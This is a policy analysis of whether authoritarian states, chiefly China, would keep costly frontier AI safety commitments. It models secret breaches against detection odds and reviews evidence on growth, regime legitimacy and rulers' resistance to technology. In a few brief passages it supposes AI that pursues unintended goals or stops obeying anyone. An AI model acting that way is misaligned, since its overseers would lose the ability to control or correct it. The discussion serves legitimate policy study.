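# Would authoritarian states keep frontier AI safety commitments that cost them growth or power?

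## The parties, the promises and a simple test of when a promise is kept

A frontier AI safety commitment is a public promise by a state or a company to test, report, limit or delay the most capable AI models to reduce their risks. Some of these promises require little more than paperwork. Others would mean giving up economic growth or strategic position, and outsiders doubt that authoritarian governments, above all China's, would keep them. This doubt became a daily political issue in September 2026, when Dario Amodei (2026), head of the American AI company Anthropic, called on developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the rate at which they improve their models so safety work could keep up. Rivals including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, as The Straits Times reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. The common reply was that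 China would never slow down and that American restraint would let it take the lead.

President Donald Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead and said, "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press report *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). Amodei had already called the argument that China would "just jump ahead" of a slower America "absolutely correct" in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. In September he placed coordination with authoritarian governments last of his three steps, to go ahead "to the extent this is possible". Beijing dismissed the call, as Rao reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026).

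All of these people were predicting a choice by one ruler and the few advisers he listens to. That choice has several parts, and two people who agree that "China would cheat" may disagree about each part.

### Terms and parties

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building more capable ones. It excludes adoption, the use of existing AI across the economy. A promise about frontier AI is therefore narrower than a promise to slow down AI in general, because a government can hold back new models while still pushing existing ones into factories and ministries.

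An authoritarian state, or autocracy, is one where voters cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. Regime survival means that the current leader or ruling party stays in power. This often goes together with the country's safety and wealth, but a ruler may reject a policy that would enrich the country if it also strengthens people who could replace him. He may also accept a poorer country if the poverty falls on people who cannot threaten him. A prediction about what China would do is therefore incomplete if it considers only the national interest.

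China matters because it builds frontier models, or nearly does. The newsletter piece *America First* describes it as the only country besides the United States with a serious AI sector, but says only America can produce a true frontier model. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work closely. The article calls this "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves effort by riding behind the leader. Drafting includes distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), reusing efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proven, reading published research, and theft.

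China's weak point is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Anthropic claims that democracies have a substantial lead in compute. It competes with Chinese laboratories and favours export controls on chips, so it is not a neutral source, but ChinaTalk also treats China as short of chips.

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia matter as hosts for data centres. *America First* does not count either among the serious developers, but both have money, energy and room to build. If a limit on compute applied only inside America and China, American and Chinese companies would be free to rent capacity in the Gulf. Because the best chips are American designs, Washington has leverage over these two governments that it does not have over a state able to make its own.

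Russia is a nuclear power with little frontier AI, so it would give up almost nothing by promising to limit its own models. It matters because of how it might react to the progress of others. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) counts preventive war among the catastrophic risks of an AI race, because states have a reason to attack before a rival gets artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain) if they believe it will let its owner dominate everyone else. This reasoning applies rather well to Russia, which has many weapons and few models.

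For promises that would slow frontier development, then, the question is mostly about China. Chinese laboratories would have less to follow if American ones slowed, which complicates the common reply to Amodei. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil from, and worse algorithms and models to steal. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China. If that is right, a Chinese promise matters less than most people in the September debate assumed. It still matters, because ChinaTalk also expects restrictions on American compute to use up a chunk of the American lead, and a long enough slowdown could eliminate the rest.

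### What a state could promise, from cheap to dear

Notifying other governments of incidents is the least demanding commitment on offer, because it doesn't slow the development of any model. An autocrat faces only embarrassment and perhaps the risk that his own public will learn of a failure he reported abroad. It is also the only commitment of its kind that Washington and Beijing had agreed on by the end of September 2026. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". The Chinese State Council confirmed a channel "for AI incidents". Both wordings appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments also set up a dialogue, which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue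 amid AI tensions* (2026).

The next promise is to test models before release. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* places the talks in Shenzhen. Exchanging practices would not oblige either side to test. Even a duty to test would leave most of a ruler's strategic position intact because, as ChinaTalk observes of release delays in general, capabilities keep growing inside the laboratory while the public waits. The delay would hurt sales and adoption, but a security ministry could in principle use the model before its release.

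Under licensing, a developer needs the state's permission before it trains or releases a model above some level of capability. Companies dislike this, but an autocrat may not mind it, since a licence also gives the state control over the company that holds it. An authoritarian state would therefore rank safety commitments, from easiest to hardest to accept, somewhat differently than a democracy would. In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed five principles for AI legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors with ever less human help), and pacing of the frontier. Embedded evaluators, outsiders with the access of an employee, are third on his list, but a government that treats its laboratories as national secrets would probably find them among the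 hardest to accept, at least if the evaluators were foreign.

A cap on compute limits how many chips, or how much computing work, a developer may use. It is the first commitment in this order that directly restrains what a state can build. The loss in capability is smaller than the cut in compute suggests, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute of the step before. If that multiple were ten, a laboratory that gave up half its compute would fall back by about a third of a step. Who bears the loss depends on how the cap is designed. A single ceiling set above what China can obtain would restrict only the United States, whereas an equal percentage cut would also hurt China, which is already short of compute.

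A pause would require the largest sacrifice. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked for a full pause on self-improving AI, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. But Amodei called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and said that pacing "does not mean halting model training". A pause would also keep a second-place country in second place. Chinese experts whom Qi quoted in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, argued that both American camps wanted to contain China and differed only over how. Their reading is partisan, but Amodei's proposal partly supports it. He wanted tighter controls on chips for China alongside the slowdown, and his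 condition, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, was that Beijing must not overtake the United States and its allies.

### Four outcomes, and a failure that resembles one of them

Compliance means that a state does what it promised and gives something up to do so. A promise is hollow if the state keeps it but would have acted the same way without it. A compute ceiling set higher than China could reach would be hollow for China. So would a duty to report "serious" incidents if each government alone decided which incidents were serious. In a secret breach, a state breaks its commitment while claiming to keep it. In an open exit, it publicly leaves or suspends the commitment.

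Keeping a hollow promise, one that requires nothing the state wouldn't have done anyway, looks the same from outside as real compliance. A record of ten kept promises, if all were hollow, is therefore almost no evidence that a government would keep an eleventh that required it to give up growth or power.

A breach that a ruler secretly ordered is hard to tell from one he failed to prevent. Suppose a ruler sincerely orders a cap on compute, but a provincial government or a company ignores him and builds a forbidden model. The ruler chose to comply, and threatening him will do little good if he cannot control a distant data centre. A ruler can also exploit this ambiguity by ordering the breach himself and blaming a rogue company when it is discovered.

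Companies can also break their promises, in democracies as well as autocracies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that OpenAI violated its commitment to give its "Superalignment" team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024.

### When does a secret breach pay?

The usual picture of an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe in order to argue against it. Two players each decide whether to race. Each receives 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, that player receives 4 and the other receives 0. Each player does better by racing, whether the other holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). Both therefore race and receive 2, although they would have received 3 if neither had raced. Only the ranking of these numbers matters, not their size. If this picture is accurate, a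 promise not to race is worthless unless it is enforced.

They object that the picture omits the danger of racing to the racer. Haste makes a state more likely to build AI with goals its makers did not intend, and such a system threatens the winner of the race as well as everyone else. They conclude that racing is generally in no one's self-interest, though it may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race. This is a good argument about the interests of states, but a ruler may weigh the same dangers differently. The matrix also leaves out the chance that the other side finds out.

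The following test can account for both. It is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are not estimates. The unit is a change of one percentage point in the ruler's chance of staying in power over a fixed period, say ten years, relative to his chance if he kept the promise.

- B is the gain from a breach that nobody answers. It includes the growth and standing that compliance would have cost him.
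- C is the loss if the other side detects the breach and answers it. Part of C is punishment, such as sanctions. The rest is the value of the agreement itself, which he forfeits when the other side goes back to racing.
- A is the ruler's own added loss from unsafe AI, meaning the extra danger that his breach creates for him. Danger from other countries' AI does not count, because he faces it either way.
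- d is the chance of timely detection.

Discovery of a breach is "timely" if it happens within the response window, the time a state has to act before the breach gives the violator a decisive advantage. Discovery after that counts as no discovery.

With probability 1 − d the breach goes unanswered and the ruler gains B. With probability d he loses C. He bears A in both cases. A breach therefore pays when

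(1 − d)B − dC − A > 0.

Multiplying out gives B − A > d(B + C), and so a breach pays only while

d < (B − A) / (B + C).

The right-hand side is the detection threshold: the chance of timely detection above which a secret breach no longer pays.

| Case | B | C | A | Detection threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate gain, little fear of unsafe AI | 10 | 15 | 2 | 32% |
| Large gain, little fear of unsafe AI | 20 | 15 | 2 | about 51% |
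| Moderate gain, strong fear of unsafe AI | 10 | 15 | 10 | 0% |

When the gain is moderate and the ruler has little fear, a 20 per cent chance of detection gives him an expected 8 − 3 − 2, a net gain of three points, so he cheats. At 40 per cent he expects 6 − 6 − 2, a net loss of two points, so he does not. Inspectors can therefore deter him even if they would miss most breaches, although arguments about verification (the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement) often treat anything short of near-certainty as useless.

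Doubling the gain to 20 raises the threshold from 32 to about 51 per cent, so the other side needs slightly better than even odds of catching the breach in time. People who expect AGI to bring a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate all rivals, will want to set B far higher still. But B is measured in percentage points of the ruler's chance of lasting the decade, so a ruler who already has a 95 per cent chance can gain five points at most, whatever the technology can do. With B at 5, C at 15 and A at 2, the threshold falls to 15 per cent. An insecure ruler has more to gain, and so does one who suspects that the other side is already cheating, because his prospects under compliance are then poor. In this way, American conduct directly affects a Chinese decision.

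Drafting also lowers B. If a Chinese laboratory broke an agreement that American laboratories kept, it would have no leader to follow. It would have to catch up without the borrowed progress that, if ChinaTalk's estimate is about right, now halves its distance from the frontier.

When A rises to 10, the threshold is zero. The ruler gains nothing from a breach even if nobody is watching, so the promise is self-enforcing. Such a promise can still matter, because he would not necessarily have held back without it. If we subtract 1.5 from a player's payoff in the matrix whenever he races, for the danger he brings on himself, racing alone yields 2.5, which is worse than the 3 from mutual restraint. Racing against a racer yields 0.5, which is still better than the 0 from holding back while the other races. He therefore races if he expects the other to race and holds back if he expects restraint.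 The agreement changes what he does without inspectors to punish him, provided he has enough assurance that the other side will hold back.

A is hard to estimate for Beijing, but it is probably above zero. According to Rao, China's minister of state security wrote in September 2026 that AI posed six principal risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime. But the minister may well have had in mind foreign AI, or AI in the hands of dissidents, and only danger from China's own frontier work would restrain that work.

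### What the test leaves out

The ruler does not know these numbers, so he acts on his beliefs about them, and the people who brief him may have reasons to distort the figures. If the true A is 10 and his advisers have persuaded him that it is 2, he will break a promise that was protecting him. Conversely, a government that overrates foreign intelligence services will behave as though d were higher than it is. Uncertainty would matter less to a ruler who considers only the average outcome. One who dreads losing power altogether will give extra weight to the worst outcomes, which could be a disaster with his own AI if he breaks the promise or a rival's victory if he keeps it.

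Every autocrat depends on a ruling coalition, the people whose support he needs to stay in power. Its members do not share the gains and losses from a breach equally, so "the ruler" cannot always be treated as one person with one B and one C. A general or the head of a state-backed laboratory might collect most of B while the leader bears most of C. Such a faction can want a breach that the leader should refuse given his own gains and losses, and it may control the information he would need to refuse it.

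The test's most serious omission is open withdrawal, because it compares secret cheating only with compliance. A state that withdraws openly loses the chance to gain an advantage before the other side can respond. But it avoids whatever part of C is punishment for lying, and it can then build at full speed without hiding the work. If leaving would improve the ruler's chances, even certain detection of cheating would not keep him in the agreement, because he would withdraw openly instead.

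## Growth as a source of legitimacy, and what slowing AI would cost a regime

A ruler who breaks a frontier AI agreement, secretly or openly, regains whatever he gave up to comply with it. Most people who expect China to do this think the motive would be economic growth. They argue that because the Chinese Communist Party holds no free elections, it must keep making people richer to keep their support, so it cannot hold back the technology most likely to do that. Political scientists call this kind of support performance legitimacy, meaning that people accept a government because it delivers results such as growth, order or national standing. But the argument holds only if slower growth would endanger the party and a limit on frontier AI would slow growth enough to matter. There is decent evidence that downturns endanger autocrats in general, but less that they endanger the Chinese Communist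 Party. The claim that a limit on frontier AI would slow growth much is weaker, at least for the first few years.

### How results become support

Authoritarian governments that justify their rule by results face what Samuel Huntington called the performance dilemma in *The Third Wave*, his 1991 book on the spread of democracy. When an elected government performs badly, voters can dismiss the party in office and keep the system. An authoritarian government has no such separation, so poor results reduce support for the whole regime. Good results help only for a time, because a government that took power to restore order or growth has less of a purpose once it has done so. The dilemma implies that a ruler will avoid any safety promise whose costs his citizens can feel, but also that an AI boom would make him secure only temporarily.

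The sociologist Zhao Dingxin applied the idea to China in a 2009 article on the Mandate of Heaven, the old doctrine that an emperor who governed badly forfeited his right to rule. He argues that Chinese rulers have long depended on performance, which makes them insecure because everyone can see when the state breaks a concrete promise. For Zhao, performance includes moral conduct and the defence of territory as well as the economy. A Chinese leader could therefore lose support if living standards stalled because he kept a safety commitment, or if breaking it led to a disaster that people blamed on him.

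Growth also pays for a regime's police and patronage. Gerschewski (2013), in *The three pillars of stability*, argues that autocracies last by combining legitimation with repression and co-optation, which means tying generals, business leaders and other powerful people to the regime. Legitimation keeps ordinary citizens compliant, repression contains the opposition, and co-optation prevents splits in the elite. Maintaining all three usually takes a constant supply of money and power. A slowdown deep enough to strain the state budget would therefore weaken the police and the patronage network as well as the ruler's public standing.

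A ruler can, however, make up for a mild slowdown. Gerschewski distinguishes "specific support", which people give in return for growth, order and social security, from "diffuse support", which attaches to what the regime represents. Nationalism, ideology, a leader's charisma and an outside threat can all supply diffuse support. A safety promise would mainly reduce a ruler's specific support, and he might make up the loss by appealing to nationalism. Gerschewski offers East Germany as a warning, because its leaders came under pressure in the 1970s to replace utopian promises with performance, failed to deliver, and left their citizens disenchanted. In China, by contrast, the party regained public legitimacy after the 1989 Tiananmen protests through a mixture of economic performance, nationalism and ideology.

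Gerschewski concedes that such cases are not systematic evidence. *Legitimation, cooptation, and repression and the survival of electoral autocracies* reports that an earlier test found his framework had limited explanatory power in autocracies with competitive elections. China is not one of these, so the result is little direct evidence about China, but it is a reason to use the three pillars to classify causes rather than to predict outcomes.

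### Do downturns bring autocrats down?

A correlation between recessions and revolutions proves little, because the threat of a coup can frighten investors and cause a recession. Researchers therefore look for downturns with causes outside politics. Burke and Leigh (2010), in *Do Output Contractions Trigger Democratic Change?*, used swings in rainfall, temperature and commodity prices across 154 countries between 1963 and 2007. They estimated that a one-year recession that cut an autocracy's growth by six percentage points raised its chance of significant democratic reform the next year by eight percentage points, according to Good Authority's summary, *Drought and Democratization* (2010). The effect is short-term, so a recession may affect when a shaky regime gives way but not whether it eventually does.

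Burke (2011), in *Economic Growth and Political Survival*, then studied individual leaders, which is closer to the question here. He used data on 160 countries from 1963 to 2001 and added another outside cause of growth, the economic fortunes of each country's export customers. He found that one extra percentage point of growth per person cut an autocrat's risk of losing office in the following year by 1.2 percentage points. That is a substantial reduction, since autocracies in his data changed leader about once a decade, a risk of roughly 10 per cent a year. However, the estimate is not very precise, and is significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weaker standard than the usual 5 per cent.

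Burke also found that purges, meaning the jailing or execution of political opponents, became about a third less likely with each extra percentage point of growth in the same year. This result is no more precise than the other, but it fits Gerschewski's account of rulers who turn to repression when they have less to hand out.

The two studies agree only in part, because they link political change to different economic shocks. In the earlier study, bad weather led to democratic change but commodity price shocks did not. In Burke's study, commodity prices and export demand affected whether leaders kept their jobs, but the estimated effects of weather were not statistically significant. If only the growth rate mattered, the source of the shock should not make this much difference. A drought ruins farmers, and a fall in export prices may hurt the elites who own the export trade, but an AI limit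 would do neither.

Burke warns that his result may not apply to changes in growth caused by a government's own policy. He suspects that those would matter at least as much, since people can hold a leader responsible for his choices. This is plausible for a tax or a lockdown, but less so for an AI model that a laboratory never trained, because nobody can observe the wages it would have raised. People tend to judge their situation against what they had before, so they would notice forgone AI growth mainly if another country visibly pulled ahead. A limit that bound both countries would make that less likely.

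The kind of downturn matters too. Krishnarajan's dissertation, *Economic Crisis and Regime Breakdown*, finds that high inflation and long slumps, in which output stays below its earlier level, destabilise regimes most. Yearly fluctuations in growth and short shocks do much less, because discontent takes time to build. On this evidence, slowing growth from 4.5 to 4.3 per cent should not endanger a regime, since output would never fall below its earlier peak.

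Decades of rising living standards do not by themselves make a modest slowdown more dangerous for Beijing. James Davies argued in 1962 that revolutions come when a long rise in living standards ends in a sharp reversal, a pattern often called the J curve, and China has had the long rise. *Income Growth and Revolutions* confirms that revolutions are more frequent after such patterns, but attributes this largely to the economic crisis at the end, not to the rise before it.

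Krishnarajan also finds that income from oil and other natural resources protected autocrats during crises between 1875 and 2014, because it let them keep paying for repression and borrowing abroad. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Russia have this protection to varying degrees, but China does not, so among authoritarian states the argument from growth applies most strongly to China. However, much of the research on downturns relies on evidence from countries unlike China. *Rainfall Agricultural Output and Persistent Democratization*, for instance, covers the world's most agricultural countries, where rain can affect the whole economy.

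### How much support the party has to lose

Chinese people report very high satisfaction with the central government when surveys ask them directly. *Understanding CCP Resilience* (2020), by Edward Cunningham, Tony Saich and Jesse Turiel of Harvard's Ash Center, draws on eight rounds of face-to-face interviews with more than 31,000 people. It reports that satisfaction rose from 86 per cent in 2003 to 93 per cent in 2016. If people answered honestly, the party has enough support to withstand an unpopular decision.

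Respondents may not have answered honestly. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) tested this with list experiments, which let people give an opinion without stating it directly. One group sees three harmless statements and says how many it agrees with, without saying which. A second group sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as support for Xi Jinping. If the average count is 2.0 in the first group and 2.7 in the second, then about 70 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement.

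The researchers ran two online surveys in June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 people matched to the census on age, gender, income and province. In June, 94 per cent said they supported Xi when asked directly, but the list experiments put his support at between 65 and 70 per cent. More than 85 per cent agreed that China's system of government is best when asked directly, compared with just over 50 per cent in the list experiments. Only 8 per cent of those unwilling to protest cited fear when asked directly, whereas the list experiments suggested that fear kept nearly 40 per cent of all respondents from protesting. The researchers treat their estimates of support as upper limits, because some respondents probably still worried that the state was watching them online.

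Hickel's *Support for government in China* compares this result with similar ones from earlier list experiments, which put support for or trust in the national leadership at 62, 66 and 77 per cent. By contrast, Wenfang Tang found that respondents hardly exaggerated their support, though Carter, Carter and Schick argue that his design gave them less anonymity. A fair reading of the evidence puts support at about two-thirds, which is more than many elected leaders have.

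The implications for a safety promise are less clear. A government with 66 per cent support has less room for an unpopular decision than one with 93 per cent. But if fear also stops 40 per cent of people from protesting, then the party's hold on power doesn't depend on their opinion of the economy, and slightly slower growth may change nothing. Neither kind of survey measures how far support would drop if growth slowed, which we would need to know to estimate B, the ruler's gain from a breach.

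### The party has already survived slower growth

China's official growth rate fell from above 10 per cent in 2010 to about 5 per cent in 2025, and the party faced no visible threat to its rule. This is a serious problem for the view that a small loss of growth would be intolerable. If the party could withstand a fall of five points, it could presumably withstand a further tenth of a point. Critics of that view add that the party also offers order, security and national pride, and that it can change the standard by which it asks people to judge it. Xi has for years called for "high-quality development" instead of growth at any price.

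The party has not yet faced a real slump, since the decline took fifteen years, incomes kept rising throughout, and growth of 5 per cent is high by most countries' standards. A lack of protests under heavy repression also tells us little about whether people are content because, as Gerschewski points out, protests depend on people's ability to protest. The economist Timur Kuran used "preference falsification", his term for the habit of hiding one's political views, to explain why the Soviet bloc fell so suddenly. An autocrat may know this history and fear slow growth more than the record justifies.

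These replies show that a deep and lasting slump could be dangerous, but they don't support the claim about small losses. The objection's other half, about nationalism, can also work against a safety promise. If people saw a frontier limit as an American device to keep China second, the leader who signed it would lose diffuse support as well. But he might gain some if he could present it as a deal between equals that protects the country from a dangerous technology. For nearly three years, the party justified the enormous economic costs of its zero-Covid policy in the name of safety, though it ended the policy after protests.

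### What a frontier limit would take from growth

China's AI plans put most weight on adoption. In August 2025 the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" guidelines, which cover industry, science, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. The main target is for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to exceed 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A ministry could meet both targets with existing models. The guidelines also include plans for better basic models and more computing power.

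The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 has a similar emphasis. In October 2025, the party's Central Committee adopted recommendations for the plan that called for AI Plus across the board and a leading position in industrial applications. It reserved "extraordinary measures" for technologies such as chips, machine tools and basic software. Frontier models are not on that list, although chips are what China would most need to build them.

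Economists disagree widely about how much growth AI will bring. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could raise world output by 7 per cent over ten years. Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), put the gain in American productivity over the same span at no more than 0.66 per cent. The two figures measure somewhat different things, but spread evenly they come to about 0.7 and 0.07 percentage points a year. Both predate the AI agents of 2026 and may be too low. For a frontier limit, the source of the gains matters more than their size. In both estimates they come from firms that use AI to do work, so a better model adds little to output until somebody uses it.

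That is why a cap on frontier training could do little harm to growth for some years. Firms take a long time to reorganise around a new technology, and a factory that has not yet connected this year's model loses nothing if next year's is late. Training is also a small part of the economy. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI investors, pledged in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That is about 127 billion a year, or 0.09 per cent of China's roughly 140 trillion yuan economy, and much of the equipment will run models for customers instead of training new ones. China is short of compute, so a cap might even speed up adoption slightly by freeing chips from training to serve the factories and ministries that AI Plus is meant to reach.

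This argument fails if growth in the 2030s depends on models that laboratories would have to build in the 2020s. A model that does nine-tenths of a job well may still need a person beside it, while a somewhat better one may not, so a modest advance at the frontier could produce a large economic gain. If AI comes to do most scientific research, a delay at the frontier would also slow invention. A limit would then cause almost no economic loss at first, but the loss would grow as firms exhausted the gains from existing models. A ruler who expects this will take the later losses into account from the beginning, but one who thinks mainly about the next few years may not.

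Chinese manufacturers would also lose export sales if only their foreign competitors had better models, but a limit that both countries kept would remove most of this disadvantage.

Prestige is harder to measure than growth. The Chinese company DeepSeek stirred national pride in January 2025 when it released a model that rivalled American ones, and the next month Xi received its founder together with the heads of much larger companies. Meeting a target for AI adoption does not bring that kind of prestige. Because prestige depends on rank, China would lose less of it if a limit held back both China and the United States than if it held back China alone, but even a shared limit would take away the hope of coming first. Losing that hope may matter more to a party that promises national rejuvenation than losing a tenth of a percentage point of growth.

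### AI can also cost a regime support

AI may take away jobs as well as add to growth, and a government that delivers higher output with fewer jobs is not delivering what most people mean by prosperity. Job losses can also become a political problem. Burke mentions, for example, that people without work have more time, which makes it easier for an opposition to organise them.

China already has a weak youth job market. Unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 reached a record 21.3 per cent in June 2023. The statistics bureau then stopped publishing the figure and later replaced it with one that excludes students. Even on the new measure, the rate was 18.9 per cent in August 2025, and the education ministry expected a record 12.7 million graduates to enter the job market in 2026. AI cannot be the main cause, since the problem predates capable AI agents, but it threatens the entry-level office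 work that many of these graduates want.

Disappointing them would also be risky for the party. Carter, Carter and Schick found that college-educated respondents were 10 to 20 points more supportive of the party than those who left after early middle school, although the gap was less consistent in their November survey. One explanation they offer is that the job market has long favoured educated members of the Han majority. If AI removes that advantage, the party will lose support in a group that has so far been friendly to it.

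Chinese officials have noticed the risk to jobs. Under the AI Plus guidelines, ministries are to assess AI's employment risks and steer innovation towards uses that create jobs. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised an arbitration case in which a company had dismissed a worker after automating his map-data job. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because the company had chosen to adopt AI and could not treat this as an unforeseeable change in circumstances. In January 2026 the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security said it would issue a policy document on AI and employment. These measures are small compared with the target of 90 per cent AI penetration.

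A ruler who fears unemployment has some reason to welcome slower frontier AI development, since more capable models would threaten more jobs. But this reason is weak, because most near-term job losses will come from the AI adoption that his own plan requires, which a cap on training would not affect. He could protect jobs by slowing adoption directly, but he would then give up growth without making frontier AI any safer.

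### The size of the gain from a breach

Burke's estimate gives a rough conversion from lost growth to the unit of B, percentage points of the ruler's chance of lasting ten years. If each point of growth lost in a year raises the ruler's risk of losing power the next year by 1.2 points, a limit that keeps growth a tenth of a point lower every year adds about 1.2 points of risk over a decade.

This assumes an average autocrat, whose risk is about 10 per cent a year. For a far more secure ruler, it probably makes more sense to raise the risk in proportion, by about 12 per cent for each point of growth lost. The right-hand column below does this for a ruler whose risk is 0.5 per cent a year, or about 5 per cent over the decade. The growth losses are illustrations, not forecasts.

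| Growth lost each year | Addition to B, average autocrat | Addition to B, very secure ruler |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 1.2 | less than 0.1 |
| 0.5 points | 6 | 0.3 |
| 1 point | 12 | 0.6 |

Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that a ruler who cheats loses 15 points if the other side catches him in time and 2 points from the added danger of unsafe AI. With a growth loss of a tenth of a point, growth alone gives neither the average autocrat nor the very secure ruler a reason to cheat, because the danger outweighs the gain even if nobody is watching. At half a point, the average autocrat cheats only if his chance of being caught is below about 19 per cent, and at a full point, only if it is below about 37 per cent. In both cases, growth alone gives the very secure ruler no reason to cheat.

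Xi is closer to the secure ruler than to the average one, as far as outsiders can tell. The figures for both are probably too high for small losses, since Krishnarajan's work suggests that a slight slowdown does little harm. They could be too low if the frontier drives most growth after 2030. On present evidence, though, growth alone gives little reason to expect Beijing to break a frontier limit that doesn't restrict adoption. If B is large for China, the reason is more likely to be power, since advanced AI could strengthen the party's control at home and its position against the United States.

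## Advanced AI as a help and a threat to a ruler's control

Advanced AI could help an autocrat watch his citizens, govern while buying the loyalty of fewer people, and keep up with the United States. It could also help someone overthrow him, or it could stop obeying anyone. A ruler who breaks a frontier limit gets more of both the help and the danger. The help adds to B, his gain from a breach, and the danger is A, the extra loss his own unsafe AI would bring him. Both are hard to measure, but political scientists and economists have studied how rulers treated earlier technologies that could keep them in power or remove them.

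### Whose losses a ruler counts

A disaster that hurts the public does not necessarily hurt the ruler. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow explain why with selectorate theory. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The ruling coalition, which they call the "winning coalition", is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. He can spend money on public goods, such as clean air, or on private rewards for his coalition, such as posts and contracts. If the coalition contains millions of voters, he can't afford to give each of them much, so he does better to spend on public goods. But he can make each member rich if the coalition is only a few hundred generals and officials.

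Members of a small coalition also have good reason to stay loyal. If a ruler needs 500 supporters from a selectorate of five million, a member who defects to a challenger has, on average, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a place in the next coalition.

Suppose a risky AI project brings in $10 billion for the ruler to distribute and exposes everyone to a harm that each person would pay $1,000 to avoid. With a coalition of 1,000 people, each member receives $10 million and the project goes ahead. With a coalition of 100 million voters, each receives $100 and wants the project stopped.

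Senior officials can escape some risks by eating specially grown food or sending their children abroad, but they have no private refuge from a disaster that kills everyone. The coalition would still be less careful than the public, because its members gain more from the project. Suppose the project carried a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and each person would demand $1 million to accept that risk. A coalition member who stood to gain $10 million would accept it, but a voter who stood to gain $100 would not. The two groups would agree only if the danger were so great that no payment could make up for it.

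An AI failure that brought down the government might kill few people but frighten the ruling coalition more than the public, because ministers and generals could lose their posts, fortunes and perhaps freedom. On this theory, a ruler will pay too little attention to AI accidents that hurt only ordinary people and much more to those that might end his rule.

The evidence for selectorate theory is weaker than its logic. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that many of its statistical results do not hold when democracy is properly controlled for. China is also an awkward case for the theory, because a small group chooses its leaders, yet the state has built many roads, schools and power stations for the wider public.

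### Why rulers block new technology

Russia barely industrialised between 1750 and 1860. On Paul Bairoch's index of industrial output per person, where Britain in 1900 equals 100, Russia rose from 6 to 8 and Austria-Hungary from 7 to 11, while Britain rose from 10 to 64. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) argues that the Russian and Austro-Hungarian elites held their countries back on purpose, because factories would have given them more to tax but would also have strengthened the people most likely to replace them. The paper calls this the "political replacement effect".

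Railways were the clearest case. The historian Alexander Gerschenkron, whom they quote, wrote that the Austro-Hungarian state came to see them as "carriers of the dreaded revolution". Shchukin, discussing landowning elites, notes that Nicholas I of Russia and Francis I of Austria both restrained railway building. Nicholas did build a line between St Petersburg and Moscow, which opened in 1851 and could also carry troops. His class was right to be afraid. Russia industrialised in earnest only after it lost the Crimean War, and the urban unrest that followed culminated in the revolution of 1905.

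The British aristocracy supported industrialisation even though it reduced the value of their land. Acemoglu and Robinson take this as evidence that elites fear losing power more than losing income, because an elite that keeps power can use it to recover some of the income. An autocrat might therefore tolerate AI that ruins whole industries, as long as it doesn't strengthen his opponents.

In their model, citizens can replace the ruler, though how hard this is varies with circumstances. If he has blocked a new technology, they gain by choosing someone who will adopt it. If he has adopted it, a successor has nothing extra to offer. But adoption also causes upheaval and makes him easier to replace, so it doesn't always make him safer.

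The table shows a simplified version with invented numbers, in which citizens consider only the present. Adopting the technology raises output by 10 per cent and halves the average cost of replacing the ruler. The actual cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 points below the average to 50 points above it. A negative cost means that people would gain from replacing him whatever happened to the technology, perhaps because he is incompetent.

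| Ruler's position | Average cost of replacing him before adoption, as % of output | Chance he loses power if he blocks | Chance he loses power if he adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under strong competition | 10 | 50% | 45% |
| Partly secure | 50 | 10% | 25% |
| Very secure | 120 | 0% | 0% |

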